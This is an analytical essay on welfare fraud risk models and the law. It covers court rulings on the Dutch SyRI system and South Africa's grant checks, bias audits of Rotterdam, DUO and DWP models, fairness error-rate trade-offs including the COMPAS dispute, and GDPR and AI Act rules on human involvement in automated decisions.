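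A foundation merged the records, replaced names with codes and ran the data through a risk model. The model awarded points for each risk indicator, with more for less probable ones, and anyone who scored above a cut-off became a potential hit. Analysts at the labour inspectorate examined the decoded hits and removed false positives. For those who remained, the minister issued a risk report, a finding that the person was worth investigating. The minister could keep the report for up to two years, and nobody had a duty to tell the person about it.

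Civil society groups and a trade union federation sued. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) tested the law against Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private life. The court found the safeguards inadequate, so it did not decide whether the legal basis was clear enough. It accepted the aim and the need for action, citing undisputed estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. The claimants argued that SyRI projects had produced nothing. The court replied that the State did not have to prove beforehand that the system worked, and that SyRI was not an unsuitable instrument.

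The State lost mainly because of secrecy. It described the model as a simple decision tree but refused to disclose the model or its indicators, arguing that citizens could then adjust their behaviour. The court therefore could not check the description. The court also found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report without knowing it existed or what had led to it.

Secrecy also made it impossible to rule out bias. The State confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that the system would link fraud to low social status or an immigrant background, though it did not find that this had happened. The State pointed out that analysts checked for false positives, but the court considered this check insufficient because the way they made the final selection was also secret.

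The court also criticised the lack of independent review. Each participating body judged whether its own data was necessary, and no outsider reviewed the combined data before the minister approved a project. The minister's advisory committee consisted of organisations with an interest in catching fraud, and its advice was not binding. The State had carried out a data protection impact assessment for the legislation, but this was before the EU's current privacy law applied, and it had not done one for any of the five projects that followed.

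The court ruled that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect. It left the general power to exchange data in place, refused to order the State to publish its risk models, and said that risk profiling did not in itself breach Article 8. A government could therefore try again with less data, published indicators and independent approval. The court never saw the model, so the judgment is poor evidence on whether SyRI was accurate or discriminatory. It more strongly supports the view that an agency cannot rely on safeguards that nobody outside it can verify.

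### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa's system for the Social Relief of Distress grant refused people money, whereas SyRI picked them out for investigation. The grant pays R370 a month to adults under 60 who have almost nothing to live on. From April 2022 people could apply only online. Software checked their names against government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and checked with their banks how much they had received that month. Anyone who had received more than the income limit, later set at R624, was ineligible. The bank's figure prevailed if the sources conflicted, and people who appealed could not submit new evidence.

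Grant approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley attributes the fall to the digital process. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the new regulations also cut the income limit from R595 to R350.

The think tank Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the rules in the High Court in Pretoria. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Judge Twala (2025) asked whether the rules were reasonable in light of the constitutional rights to equality and social security. Much of the reasoning would fit the five-step test, although the judge applied a different one.

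Judge Twala agreed that the state needs safeguards against fraud when it pays millions of people, but held that it may not use those safeguards to keep out people who qualify. The online-only rule failed because many poor people have no smartphone or internet access. The government suggested that they could borrow a phone from a relative or their chief. The judge called this irrelevant, and saw no good reason to deny them the help that applicants for other grants could get at an office.

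Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, since they still listed people who had stopped studying or working. The government said applicants should keep their details up to date. The judge called this absurd because the databases belonged to the government.

The bank check had a more basic flaw. Twala read "income" in the regulations as money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, but the software counted every deposit. Someone with no income who received R700 to buy school shoes for a neighbour's child would have exceeded the limit. Like Robodebt's averaging, the software used a figure that was easy to obtain instead of the one the law required.

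Nobody knows how many people the checks wrongly excluded. The applicants cited a 2021 report suggesting that the grant system falsely rejected 35% of eligible claimants, or about 4.5 million people. That estimate predates the 2022 rules, and the judge did not adopt it.

The National Treasury argued that no other method could prove individual income as reliably, and that without a bank check, people who did not need the grant would get it. It also said that leaving one-off payments out of "income" would raise the cost by up to R60 billion a year. Twala considered the cost estimates speculative. The order invalidated both the database and bank checks, required the agency to accept applications at its offices, and allowed new evidence on appeal. The judge left the size of the grant to the government but told it to produce a plan for raising the grant and the income limit.

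The Treasury has some reason to worry about verification, because the order left the agency with applicants' own declarations and a questionnaire. However, the claimants had offered a fallback that would have let the agency resume the bank check after fixing the faults. An agency could, for example, ask an applicant about a large deposit instead of refusing the application because of it.

The ruling may be overturned. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that the government warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, while the judges questioned whether the government's kiosks and other assistance did enough for people without phones or digital skills. The court had not given judgment by 25 November, when *Decision on basic income support delayed until court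 ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reported that about 8 million people were receiving the grant.

### Can rights be scored?

Many lawyers are uneasy about grading harm to rights at all. Rights exist partly to protect individuals when a policy benefits everyone else, and scoring the harm makes it easier for officials to trade that protection away. Canada's questionnaire lets them do this because its points are interchangeable. A score can also make a guess look like a measurement. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Fundamental rights impact assessment* warns that nobody can hard-code compliance with rights into software and that each use needs its own examination.

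Mantelero accepts much of this and rejects any composite index on legal grounds. Protecting personal data well does not make a discriminatory credit-scoring system acceptable. The grades are meant only to help a team that has listed thirty possible harms decide which to deal with first, and judge whether a design change has made any of them less likely.

Some interferences are also unlawful even if they score low in an impact assessment. Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, whom Mantelero cites, argue that an organisation may not go ahead with data processing that would clearly violate fundamental rights, so an impact assessment is useful only in borderline cases. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights similarly requires any limit on a right to respect the essence of that right. A city that added points for ethnic origin could not defend the practice by showing that the points changed only a dozen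 decisions.

This answers the objection only in part, because Mantelero still allows trade-offs. A competing interest can justify even a high impact, provided the assessor weighs it after grading each right separately. The advantage over a composite score is that the agency has to name the interest it puts first and give reasons a court can examine.

Low grades may be the bigger practical problem, because a team that marks an impact "low" may never weigh it. Twala described the people who depend on R370 a month as not knowing where their next meal will come from, but losing that amount can look minor to an official filling in a form. Mantelero suggests involving those affected when setting the grades, which would make this mistake less likely.

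## Reviewing the training data and the model's errors

To grade the risk of discrimination, an assessor needs to know how the model treats different groups and where it goes wrong. A machine-learning model learns patterns from past cases, so the review should start there. Outsiders rarely see this data, but Rotterdam is an exception.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent two years asking European governments for the models they used to look for welfare fraud. Rotterdam handed over its model and the code used to build it. The city refused to release the training data, but had accidentally left that data, without names or postcodes, in the source code of a file of charts.

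About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. Between 2017 and 2021 the city used the model to rank them by risk, and each year it investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. Some only had to provide documents such as bank statements, but investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted their toothbrushes. The model combines 315 inputs through 500 small decision trees, each correcting some of the mistakes of the trees before it, so nobody can tell how it treats young people or migrants just by reading the trees.

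### What does the label record?

The name of a label, or recorded outcome, can be misleading. Rotterdam labelled people in its training data "yes fraud" or "no fraud", but "yes fraud" included people who had broken a rule by accident. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it wanted to spot changes in people's circumstances quickly and correct their benefits. A label that combines fraud with mistakes suits that purpose, but it is weak grounds for an intrusive investigation, such as a search of someone's bathroom.

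The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) sets out how the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) classifies overpayments in its statistics. An overpayment counts as fraud if the claimant gave wrong information or failed to report a change, and the department suspects intent. Without that suspicion, it counts as claimant error. If a public body caused the mistake, it counts as official error. Official error accounted for £1.1 billion of overpayments in 2025–26. A model trained on all overpayments would partly learn which claimants the department itself tends to overpay.

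Even with separate categories, someone has to decide where each case belongs. When a claimant fails to declare income from another benefit, DWP sometimes classes this as claimant error, even though its own records show the other benefit. The head of the National Audit Office has argued since 2018–19 that these are official errors. Failure to consider such income led to £62 million in overpayments in 2025–26, across the benefits DWP measured that year.

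A label can also record an official's decision, which may be wrong. DWP uses a machine-learning model to check requests for Universal Credit advances, which help people pay their bills until their first benefit payment. The department's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a flag as correct if an official then refused the advance. The model also learns from the outcomes of past requests, according to the department's transparency record, also called *Universal Credit Advances Model*. If officials wrongly refused people who couldn't find a document in time, the model could learn to flag similar people, and if officials refused them too, the assessment would count those flags as correct.

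As a sensible precaution, DWP mixes flagged requests with some that the model rated low-risk, and does not tell officials the score or that the model sent the request. The flag should have little direct influence on the decision. This does not help if officials apply a bad rule or distrust certain applicants, so a reviewer should also have someone decide a sample of old cases again without seeing the original outcome.

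### Who was checked in the past?

An agency usually knows the truth only about people it has checked. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose two groups contain the same number of overpaid people, but the agency checks one group at four times the rate of the other. It picks people at random within each group, and checking an overpaid person always reveals the overpayment.

| | Group A | Group B |
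|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Overpaid in reality | 500 | 500 |
| Checked at random | 2,000 (20%) | 500 (5%) |
| Overpayments found | 100 | 25 |
| Recorded rate if unchecked people count as clean | 1.0% | 0.25% |
| Rate among people checked | 5% | 5% |

If the agency records everyone it has not checked as correctly paid, Group A appears four times as likely to have been overpaid, only because more of its members were checked. If the agency then divides next year's 2,500 checks in proportion to the recorded rates, Group A gets 2,000 again and Group B gets 500. The results will be about the same, and managers may take them as confirmation that Group A is overpaid more often. If the agency instead sends all 2,500 checks to Group A, it will find 125 overpayments there and none in Group B, because it will have checked no one in Group B.

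One remedy is to train the model only on people the agency checked. That works here because the checks were random. But suppose all 500 checks in Group B followed tip-offs, and half the tip-offs were right. The agency would find 250 overpayments among 500 people, a rate of 50%, compared with 5% in Group A. A model trained on those cases would learn that Group B was ten times as risky.

Rotterdam's training data had this second problem. The city had investigated the people in it at random, after anonymous tips, or in "theme" investigations of a particular group, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half of them had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of those in the city's random sample. If tips uncovered more breaches than theme investigations did, and more often concerned women, the model would have learned to associate women with wrongdoing. Lighthouse Reports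 could not tell which groups this affected, because the leaked data did not show how the city had selected each person.

The shortage of young people in the training data is easier to show. Age was by far the model's most important input, and younger people got higher scores. People under 27 made up nearly 7% of the city's welfare recipients, so a representative training set of that size would have included about 880 of them, but this one included only 52. The model was therefore scoring roughly 2,000 young people based on very few examples.

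The model was not very good at finding breaches either. The city's own evaluation found it only 50% more accurate than picking people at random. If that refers to precision, and random checks find breaches in 21% of cases, then about 32% of the people it selected had broken a rule and roughly two in three had done nothing wrong.

Random checks inconvenience people who are not under suspicion, but they are the best way to find out what an agency has been missing. DWP uses random samples to estimate fraud and error in its main benefits, and in 2025–26 the sampled benefits made up 91% of its benefit spending. It does not randomly sample advances. The department's most senior official wrote in a letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), that DWP infers the level of advances fraud from its wider statistics. However, the department mixes some low-risk requests in with the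 flagged ones, which gives it some idea of what the model misses.

### Which inputs stand in for origin, sex or disability?

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the risk model explicitly used citizenship. Proxies are harder to spot, particularly if there is a reasonable argument for using them. DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, used a risk score to find students who claimed the grant for living away from home but still lived with their parents. The three inputs were type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) reports that DUO scored more than 350,000 students between 2012 and 2023.

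A student who claims to have moved out but is registered near their parents may well still live at home. However, students with a non-European migration background tend to live closer to their parents after they leave. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024), the algorithm was twice as likely to label them high-risk as students of Dutch descent.

DUO did not need to know any student's origin to discover this. For the first audit, the non-profit Algorithm Audit used figures from the national statistics office on the countries of birth and origin of whole groups of students. The 2025 study tried a method that needs no such figures, using software to sort students into clusters with similar characteristics and look for clusters that the algorithm treated unusually harshly. The worst-affected cluster contained many vocational students who lived close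 to their parents, which matched the groups the first audit had found to be disadvantaged. An agency without access to origin statistics could use this method to find suspicious patterns, although someone would still have to recognise which group a cluster represented.

A proxy may also help to predict fraud, so finding one does not settle whether the agency can justify using it. NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024) quotes a spokesperson for the education minister, who said that people could expect solid reasons for criteria like DUO's and that the government had not provided them. In November 2024 the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had violated EU privacy law, according to DataGuidance's *AP finds DUO use of algorithms in education discriminatory*.

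A reviewer with access to the model can measure how much a proxy affects its results. Lighthouse Reports ran two tests on Rotterdam's model. The simpler test, statistical parity, compares how often the model flags different groups, using the data unchanged. Parents appeared in the high-risk group about 1.7 times as often as their share of the data would predict. The second test, controlled statistical parity, changes one characteristic and holds the rest constant. The journalists made two copies of the data, one in which everyone was a parent and one in which nobody was, and ran the model on both. With one child each, people were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of only 1.09. Most of the gap therefore came from characteristics that often go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship.

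Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the controlled test, where the journalists changed only the recorded sex, the gap was almost 0.02, so other differences between men and women had been offsetting part of the penalty for being a woman.

Language had a much bigger effect. About 20 of the 315 inputs concerned language, and changing everyone's recorded Dutch from good to poor made them about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged. The Dutch human rights institute regards selection by language as indirect discrimination on the basis of origin. Language is an imperfect proxy for origin, however, since people recorded as speaking Turkish were under-represented in the high-risk group. The effects of different characteristics also added up. When the journalists gave everyone the characteristics of a migrant mother, the model flagged more than five times as many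 people as when they gave everyone those of a single Dutch man.

Changing one characteristic at a time in these tests can create implausible people, such as a 65-year-old with a toddler. More importantly, Lighthouse Reports did not have the labels, so it could show that the model flagged some groups more often, but not whether the model was wrong about them more often.

In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue that Rotterdam could have identified the biases before it used the model, by examining the categories in light of the history of Dutch welfare. This is convincing for the language inputs, which anyone with the list could have questioned, but examining the categories would not have revealed that the data contained only 52 young people. The city's code included a script to test whether the model over-selected people by sex, age, district or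 relationship status, but the city confirmed that it had not used it. Other internal tests did find bias. The city changed the inputs four times, then suspended the model in 2021 because it could not remove the bias.

Cursor's *State Commission* reports that a Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism recommended in 2026 that public services stop using data-driven profiling, because filtering people by postcode, education or income can easily lead to unlawful discrimination. Random selection avoids this but finds fewer errors. In the earlier city example, 2,000 random checks would find 100 overpayments where the model found 600, and would disturb 500 more people who had been paid correctly. However, everyone would be equally likely to be checked, and a city that cares about equal treatment could reasonably accept disturbing the extra 500 people if each check meant only ten minutes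 of paperwork.

### Are the records linked correctly and still relevant?

Many fraud models combine records from several offices, and a wrong match can assign one person's income to another or, as in Robodebt, count the same earnings twice. Even a low error rate matters when few people have been overpaid. If the city matched 1% of its 19,000 correctly paid recipients to someone else's earnings, 190 might appear to have undeclared income. Together with the 1,000 real overpayments, that would make 1,190 apparent overpayments, and nearly one in six would be false.

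The errors may also mainly affect certain groups, such as people whose names have several spellings in the Latin alphabet. A reviewer can check by comparing a few hundred linked files with documents from the people concerned and counting the mistakes for each group.

Records can also contain values that nobody understands. Rotterdam had numerical codes for 265 languages but gave many recipients the code "0", and admitted it did not know what this meant. The model used the code anyway, and people who had it were over-represented in the high-risk group.

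Data that was once accurate can become misleading when the law changes. From 2015 the Netherlands gave university students loans instead of grants, so for several years only vocational students could claim the grant for living away from home. Any fraud DUO found among new claims in those years therefore involved vocational students. Training data drawn from those cases would have excluded university students, who became eligible again after the government abolished the loan system.

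Changes in the population can have similar effects. Spending on Universal Credit rose from £65.3 billion to £79.2 billion between 2024–25 and 2025–26, partly because DWP was moving people onto it from older benefits. Few of its claimants are over 66, because people that age qualify only through a partner or after a move from tax credits. The advances model was 49 times as likely to flag their requests as those of people aged 35 to 44, and the flags were less than a quarter as likely to be correct. DWP advises caution with these figures because the over-66s made only 0.1% of the requests. A plausible explanation is that the training data contained few legitimate claimants of that age and the model counted the age itself as a sign of a suspicious request.

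### Error rates by group

A reviewer who trusts the data can then compare the model's errors across groups. Accuracy has several meanings, and a model usually cannot be equally accurate for every group under all of them.

Suppose that 5% of the city's 20,000 recipients have been overpaid, and that in a second group of the same size the rate is 10%. In both groups, the model catches 60% of overpayments and has a precision of 30%, meaning that 30% of the people it flags have been overpaid.

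| | Base rate 5% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Correct flags | 600 | 1,200 |
| Wrong flags | 1,400 | 2,800 |
| Paid correctly | 19,000 | 18,000 |
| False positive rate | 7.4% | 15.6% |

Someone in the second group who has been paid correctly is more than twice as likely to be flagged as someone like them in the first. This follows from an identity:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

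Here *p* is the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) is the precision, and TPR (true positive rate) is the share of real cases that the model catches. In a group of *N* people, the model correctly flags *N* × *p* × TPR. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which at a precision of 30% is 70/30, or about 2.3. Multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the *N* × (1 − *p*) people without an overpayment gives the false positive rate.

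If PPV and TPR are the same in both groups, only the first factor can make their false positive rates differ. That factor is about 0.053 at a base rate of 5% and 0.111 at 10%. The false positive rates can then be equal only if the base rates are equal or the model never wrongly flags anyone.

The city could insist on a false positive rate of 7.4% in both groups, but then precision or the share of overpayments caught would have to differ between them. If the model still catches 60% of overpayments in the second group, its precision there has to rise to 47.5%, so a flagged person in that group would be more likely to have been overpaid than a flagged person in the first. If precision stays at 30%, the model can catch only 28% of the second group's overpayments.

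The most important measure depends on what the city does with a flag. If the city stops payments as soon as someone is flagged, the false positive rate matters most, because it is the chance that a person who has done nothing wrong loses their income. Precision matters more to an official who has to decide how seriously to take a flag. If the city instead used the model to offer people extra help, it should worry most about the people the model missed.

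### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became widely known because of COMPAS, a score that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores with what defendants later did. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been labelled high-risk, while white defendants who did reoffend were almost twice as likely as Black defendants who did to have been labelled low-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups.

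Both sides could be right because they used different measures. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, derived the identity above and applied it to the dispute. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With base rates that far apart, if a score is equally reliable for both groups, at least one of its error rates must differ between them.

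The identity also shows how much of the gap the base rates can explain. The factor *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. If precision and detection had been equal for both groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 1.6 times as high as for white defendants. ProPublica found a larger gap, partly because COMPAS also missed more of the white defendants who reoffended. Northpointe's argument therefore explains much of the difference, but not all of it.

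ProPublica's measure, the false positive rate, matters more when a high score can lead to detention. A defendant who would not have reoffended is not helped by high scores being equally reliable on average. The opposing argument is that equal false positive rates would make the same score mean different things for Black and white defendants, and a judge who didn't know this would misread it. Chouldechova also examined the effects of unequal errors under a hypothetical sentencing system. The choice between the two kinds of equality matters less when a score can do less harm to a person.

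The dispute also depends on the recorded base rates being accurate. Crime records include only offences that come to the authorities' attention, so they depend on where the police look, just as benefit records depend on whom the agency checks. Groups A and B had the same true rate of overpayment, but their recorded rates differed by a factor of four. An agency that uses different base rates to defend unequal false alarm rates should first show that it did not create the difference itself.

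### The UK's fairness analysis

DWP's analysis of its advances model shows how an agency applies such measures. The department started publishing the results under outside pressure. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an earlier internal version, which the legal charity Public Law Project obtained through a freedom of information request. That version showed disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. According to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee then concluded that the department had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning, and DWP promised to publish its analysis of bias.

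The assessment published in July 2025 covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It gives two ratios for each group, both relative to a comparison group. The first compares how often the model referred requests to an official, and the second compares how often those referrals were correct, meaning that the official refused to pay. The last column below is calculated from DWP's ratios and shows each group's wrong referrals per request, relative to the comparison group, if 30% of the comparison group's referrals were correct. The assessment does not give the real figure, so the 30% comes from the city example.

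| Group (comparison group) | Referrals | Correct referrals | Wrong referrals per request, at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 (aged 35–44) | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.52 |
| Aged 45–54 (aged 35–44) | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.43 |
| Aged 55–65 (aged 35–44) | 2.80 | 0.58 | 3.30 |
| Non-UK nationals (UK nationals) | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.30 |
| Couples (single claimants) | 0.83 | 0.24 | 1.10 |
| Reported an illness (did not) | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

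DWP regards a result as good if the two ratios are consistent, because it thinks a fraud model should refer a group more often if more of that group's requests are fraudulent. The model failed this test for people over 45, since it referred them more often even though those referrals were less likely to be right. DWP also judged the result for non-UK nationals inconsistent. It decided to retrain the model to reduce both disparities, but concluded that there was minimal concern of discrimination and kept using it.

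The standard is too lenient, because DWP treats two ratios as consistent whenever both are above 1 or both are below 1. It called the result for couples good because both ratios were below 1. But the model referred couples 83% as often as single claimants, and those referrals were only 24% as likely to be correct. Officials therefore confirmed a fifth as many frauds per request among couples (0.83 × 0.24 = 0.20). Under the 30% assumption, couples also had slightly more wrong referrals than single claimants, despite fewer referrals overall.

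The result for non-UK nationals resembles the COMPAS dispute. Their referrals were about as reliable as those of UK nationals, which DWP could cite in the model's defence. But they were referred 2.27 times as often, so their requests were also at least 2.27 times as likely to be wrongly referred, whatever the true precision. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, describes the model as "riddled with algorithmic bias". The ratios alone don't justify that conclusion, because fraud may be more common among requests in some groups. DWP adds that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a fraudulent request can make an honest group look risky.

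The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, also looked into the model. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says that it received confidential information from the department and was assured that nationality, "or similar", was not a risk factor. The watchdog closed the case, satisfied that the model did not put EU citizens at greater risk of disadvantage. The assurance about inputs is weak support for that conclusion, since DUO's score did not include origin either. The ratio of 2.27 covers all non-UK nationals, so the watchdog would need separate referral and error rates for EU citizens to find out how the model treated them.

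Age was the only protected characteristic that DWP tested in its assessment. Claimants can choose whether to answer questions about characteristics such as ethnicity and religion, and DWP analyses the answers only if at least 70% of the people concerned have responded. Too few of the people whom the model flagged had done so. DWP also tested nationality, which it treated as unprotected, although the Equality Act's definition of race includes nationality. The department could try the Dutch approach and ask the national statistics office for group figures on ethnicity.

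In the department's favour, the burden on most claimants seems small. The model referred requests from people over 66 at 49.24 times the rate for people aged 35 to 44. The rate for the older group cannot exceed 100%, so the rate for the younger group was at most about 2%. When officials approved a referred request, the median delay was one day. DWP also found the model 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as random selection.

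The model's benefit is also small. Schofield's letter says that over three years officials refused about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, saving less than £5 million. The department paid out £0.8 billion in advances in 2024–25 alone. A saving this small would make large disparities harder to justify under the proportionality test, although Schofield credits the department's wider controls with preventing far more fraud.

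Outsiders cannot do the rest of the data review because DWP withheld its answers about the model's training data from the December 2025 transparency record, including how complete and representative the data was and how staff had cleaned it. The department relied on an exemption in freedom of information law. It is hard to see how fraudsters could exploit a statement that, for example, the training data contained too few people over 60, although there is a case for keeping some of the model's inputs from them.

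In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and for the referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no rates. It said that DWP did not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", which may not cover a model that flags claims for an official to review. A month later DWP was testing another model that would choose Universal Credit claims for review, and again said that staff would make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

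### What a data review cannot show

Tests on past cases do not guarantee that a model will behave the same way on new ones, as Amsterdam found in its welfare pilot. They also provide little information about how a wrong flag affects a person. DWP's figure of a one-day delay, for example, covers only people whose advances officials approved. It excludes anyone an official wrongly refused, who may have had no money until the first benefit payment arrived.

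A reviewer also cannot tell from the training data and the scores what officials will do with a flag. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there is still little evidence on how such systems behave within the organisations that use them. The audit used five years of real decisions to follow disparities through the whole recruitment process, whereas most reviews stop when the model produces its score.

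At DUO, such a review would have missed part of the discrimination. The accountancy firm PwC found that officials had added to it when they chose which students to examine more closely (DutchNews.nl, 2024). They carried out more checks in areas where many immigrants lived. They also considered fraud less likely if a student lived in a student house, which put students with a migration background at a disadvantage because fewer of them lived in one. Removing distance from the score would not have changed either practice.

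The combined effect was visible in the court cases in which DUO tried to reclaim the grant. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, 98% of these cases involved students with a migration background. The students won one in four because inspectors had made many mistakes after the algorithm had run.

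## What the law counts as meaningful human involvement

At DUO, officials reviewed students before any penalty, and the discrimination got worse. Yet the law often protects people more strongly against a decision a computer made alone than against one an official approved. Agencies therefore have an incentive to include an official in the process, even one who does very little.

### "Based solely on automated processing"

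Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's highest court treats this as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes the right. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Public bodies mostly need such a law, because someone who depends on a benefit to pay the rent can hardly refuse consent.

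The word "solely" creates a loophole. The city in the earlier example could have an official click "approve" on all 2,000 flags. Read literally, Article 22 would then not apply, and the city would not need an authorising law. *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, by barristers at Cloisters, describes this wording as a long-standing concern.

In guidelines they revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities tried to close the loophole. They wrote that human involvement had to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needed the authority and competence to change the decision, and had to consider all the relevant data. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and the first major ruling took a different approach.

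### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency what data it held about her. It told her her score and outlined the method, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

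In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set three conditions for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The credit agency SCHUFA's score qualified because it was calculated automatically and, as the German court had found, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

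The judges feared that any narrower reading would let organisations get around Article 22. Under such a reading, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score worked. In a document published by the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal, the government accepts that a decision is therefore automated if it depends mainly on an automatically generated probability, even if a human takes the final step.

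How the ruling applies is less clear when one agency both runs the model and employs the official, because the court stressed that three parties were involved. The court also gave no figure for "strongly". As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the outcome depended on a factual finding about how lenders behaved.

How often an agency's officials agree with its model is relevant evidence, but only when considered alongside the model's precision. Only 600 of the city's 2,000 flags are correct. If officials confirmed 1,950 flags, at least 1,350 of those confirmations would be wrong, which would be strong evidence that they were deferring to the model. But if 1,950 flags had been correct, careful officials would have confirmed just as many.

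### The right to an explanation

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check had found her a bad risk. The credit agency later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people in her position have a right to an explanation of how the organisation actually used their data to reach the result.

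Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is a sufficient explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A benefits office might write that the model would not have flagged a claimant if the recorded earnings had been €150 lower. The claimant could check the recorded earnings against a payslip. If an organisation believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

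This right covers only automated decisions within Article 22. If an official's review is meaningful, the claimant loses the right, even if the official relied partly on the score. Article 86 of the AI Act will fill part of the gap by letting people ask what role a high-risk system played in a decision about them, including one an official made.

### Later rulings and a proposed change

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to sort job-seekers by whether their chances of finding work were high, medium or low, and to give most support to the middle group. Advisers would discuss the result with the job-seeker and have the final say on the group. The data protection authority stopped the project in August 2020, months before its national launch. Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, the case came before Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023).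 The court did not treat the advisers' final say as settling the case, and ordered a lower court to reconsider it.

According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the lower court then found the system lawful because advisers kept full authority and could use other information to override it. By then the AMS had already deleted everything, and VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that it will not revive the project. Because the system never launched nationally, there was no national record of how often advisers departed from it. The court therefore had much less evidence of what advisers would do under a heavy workload than of what they were allowed to do.

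People who challenge a score may also struggle to prove that anyone relied on it. In a case before the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), a mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019. The data protection authority ordered the credit agency to explain the score, and a lower court dismissed the agency's appeal because the agency's customers generally gave such scores great weight. The high court overturned that ruling because the lower court had not established that a specific decision about this man had relied on the score. In Germany, the appeal court OLG München (2025) similarly required claimants to show that a decision in their own case rested at least largely on the score. A benefit claimant could face the same difficulty, because the benefits agency holds the records of how its officials use the model.

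A pending Austrian case gives the CJEU another chance to clarify the rule. It concerns an online shop that used automated risk scores to restrict how customers could pay (Westphal, 2025, *Scope of GDPR curbs on automated credit scoring*).

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a change to Article 22, and the digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, member states then removed the change from a draft compromise. That draft was a negotiating position, and any final text would also need the European Parliament's agreement.

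### The AI Act

Article 22 can ban a decision because no human took part, whereas the AI Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system. The Act's main oversight rules divide the work between the company that supplies the system and the agency that uses it. These rules apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

Article 14 deals with design. The supplier must build the system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

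- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

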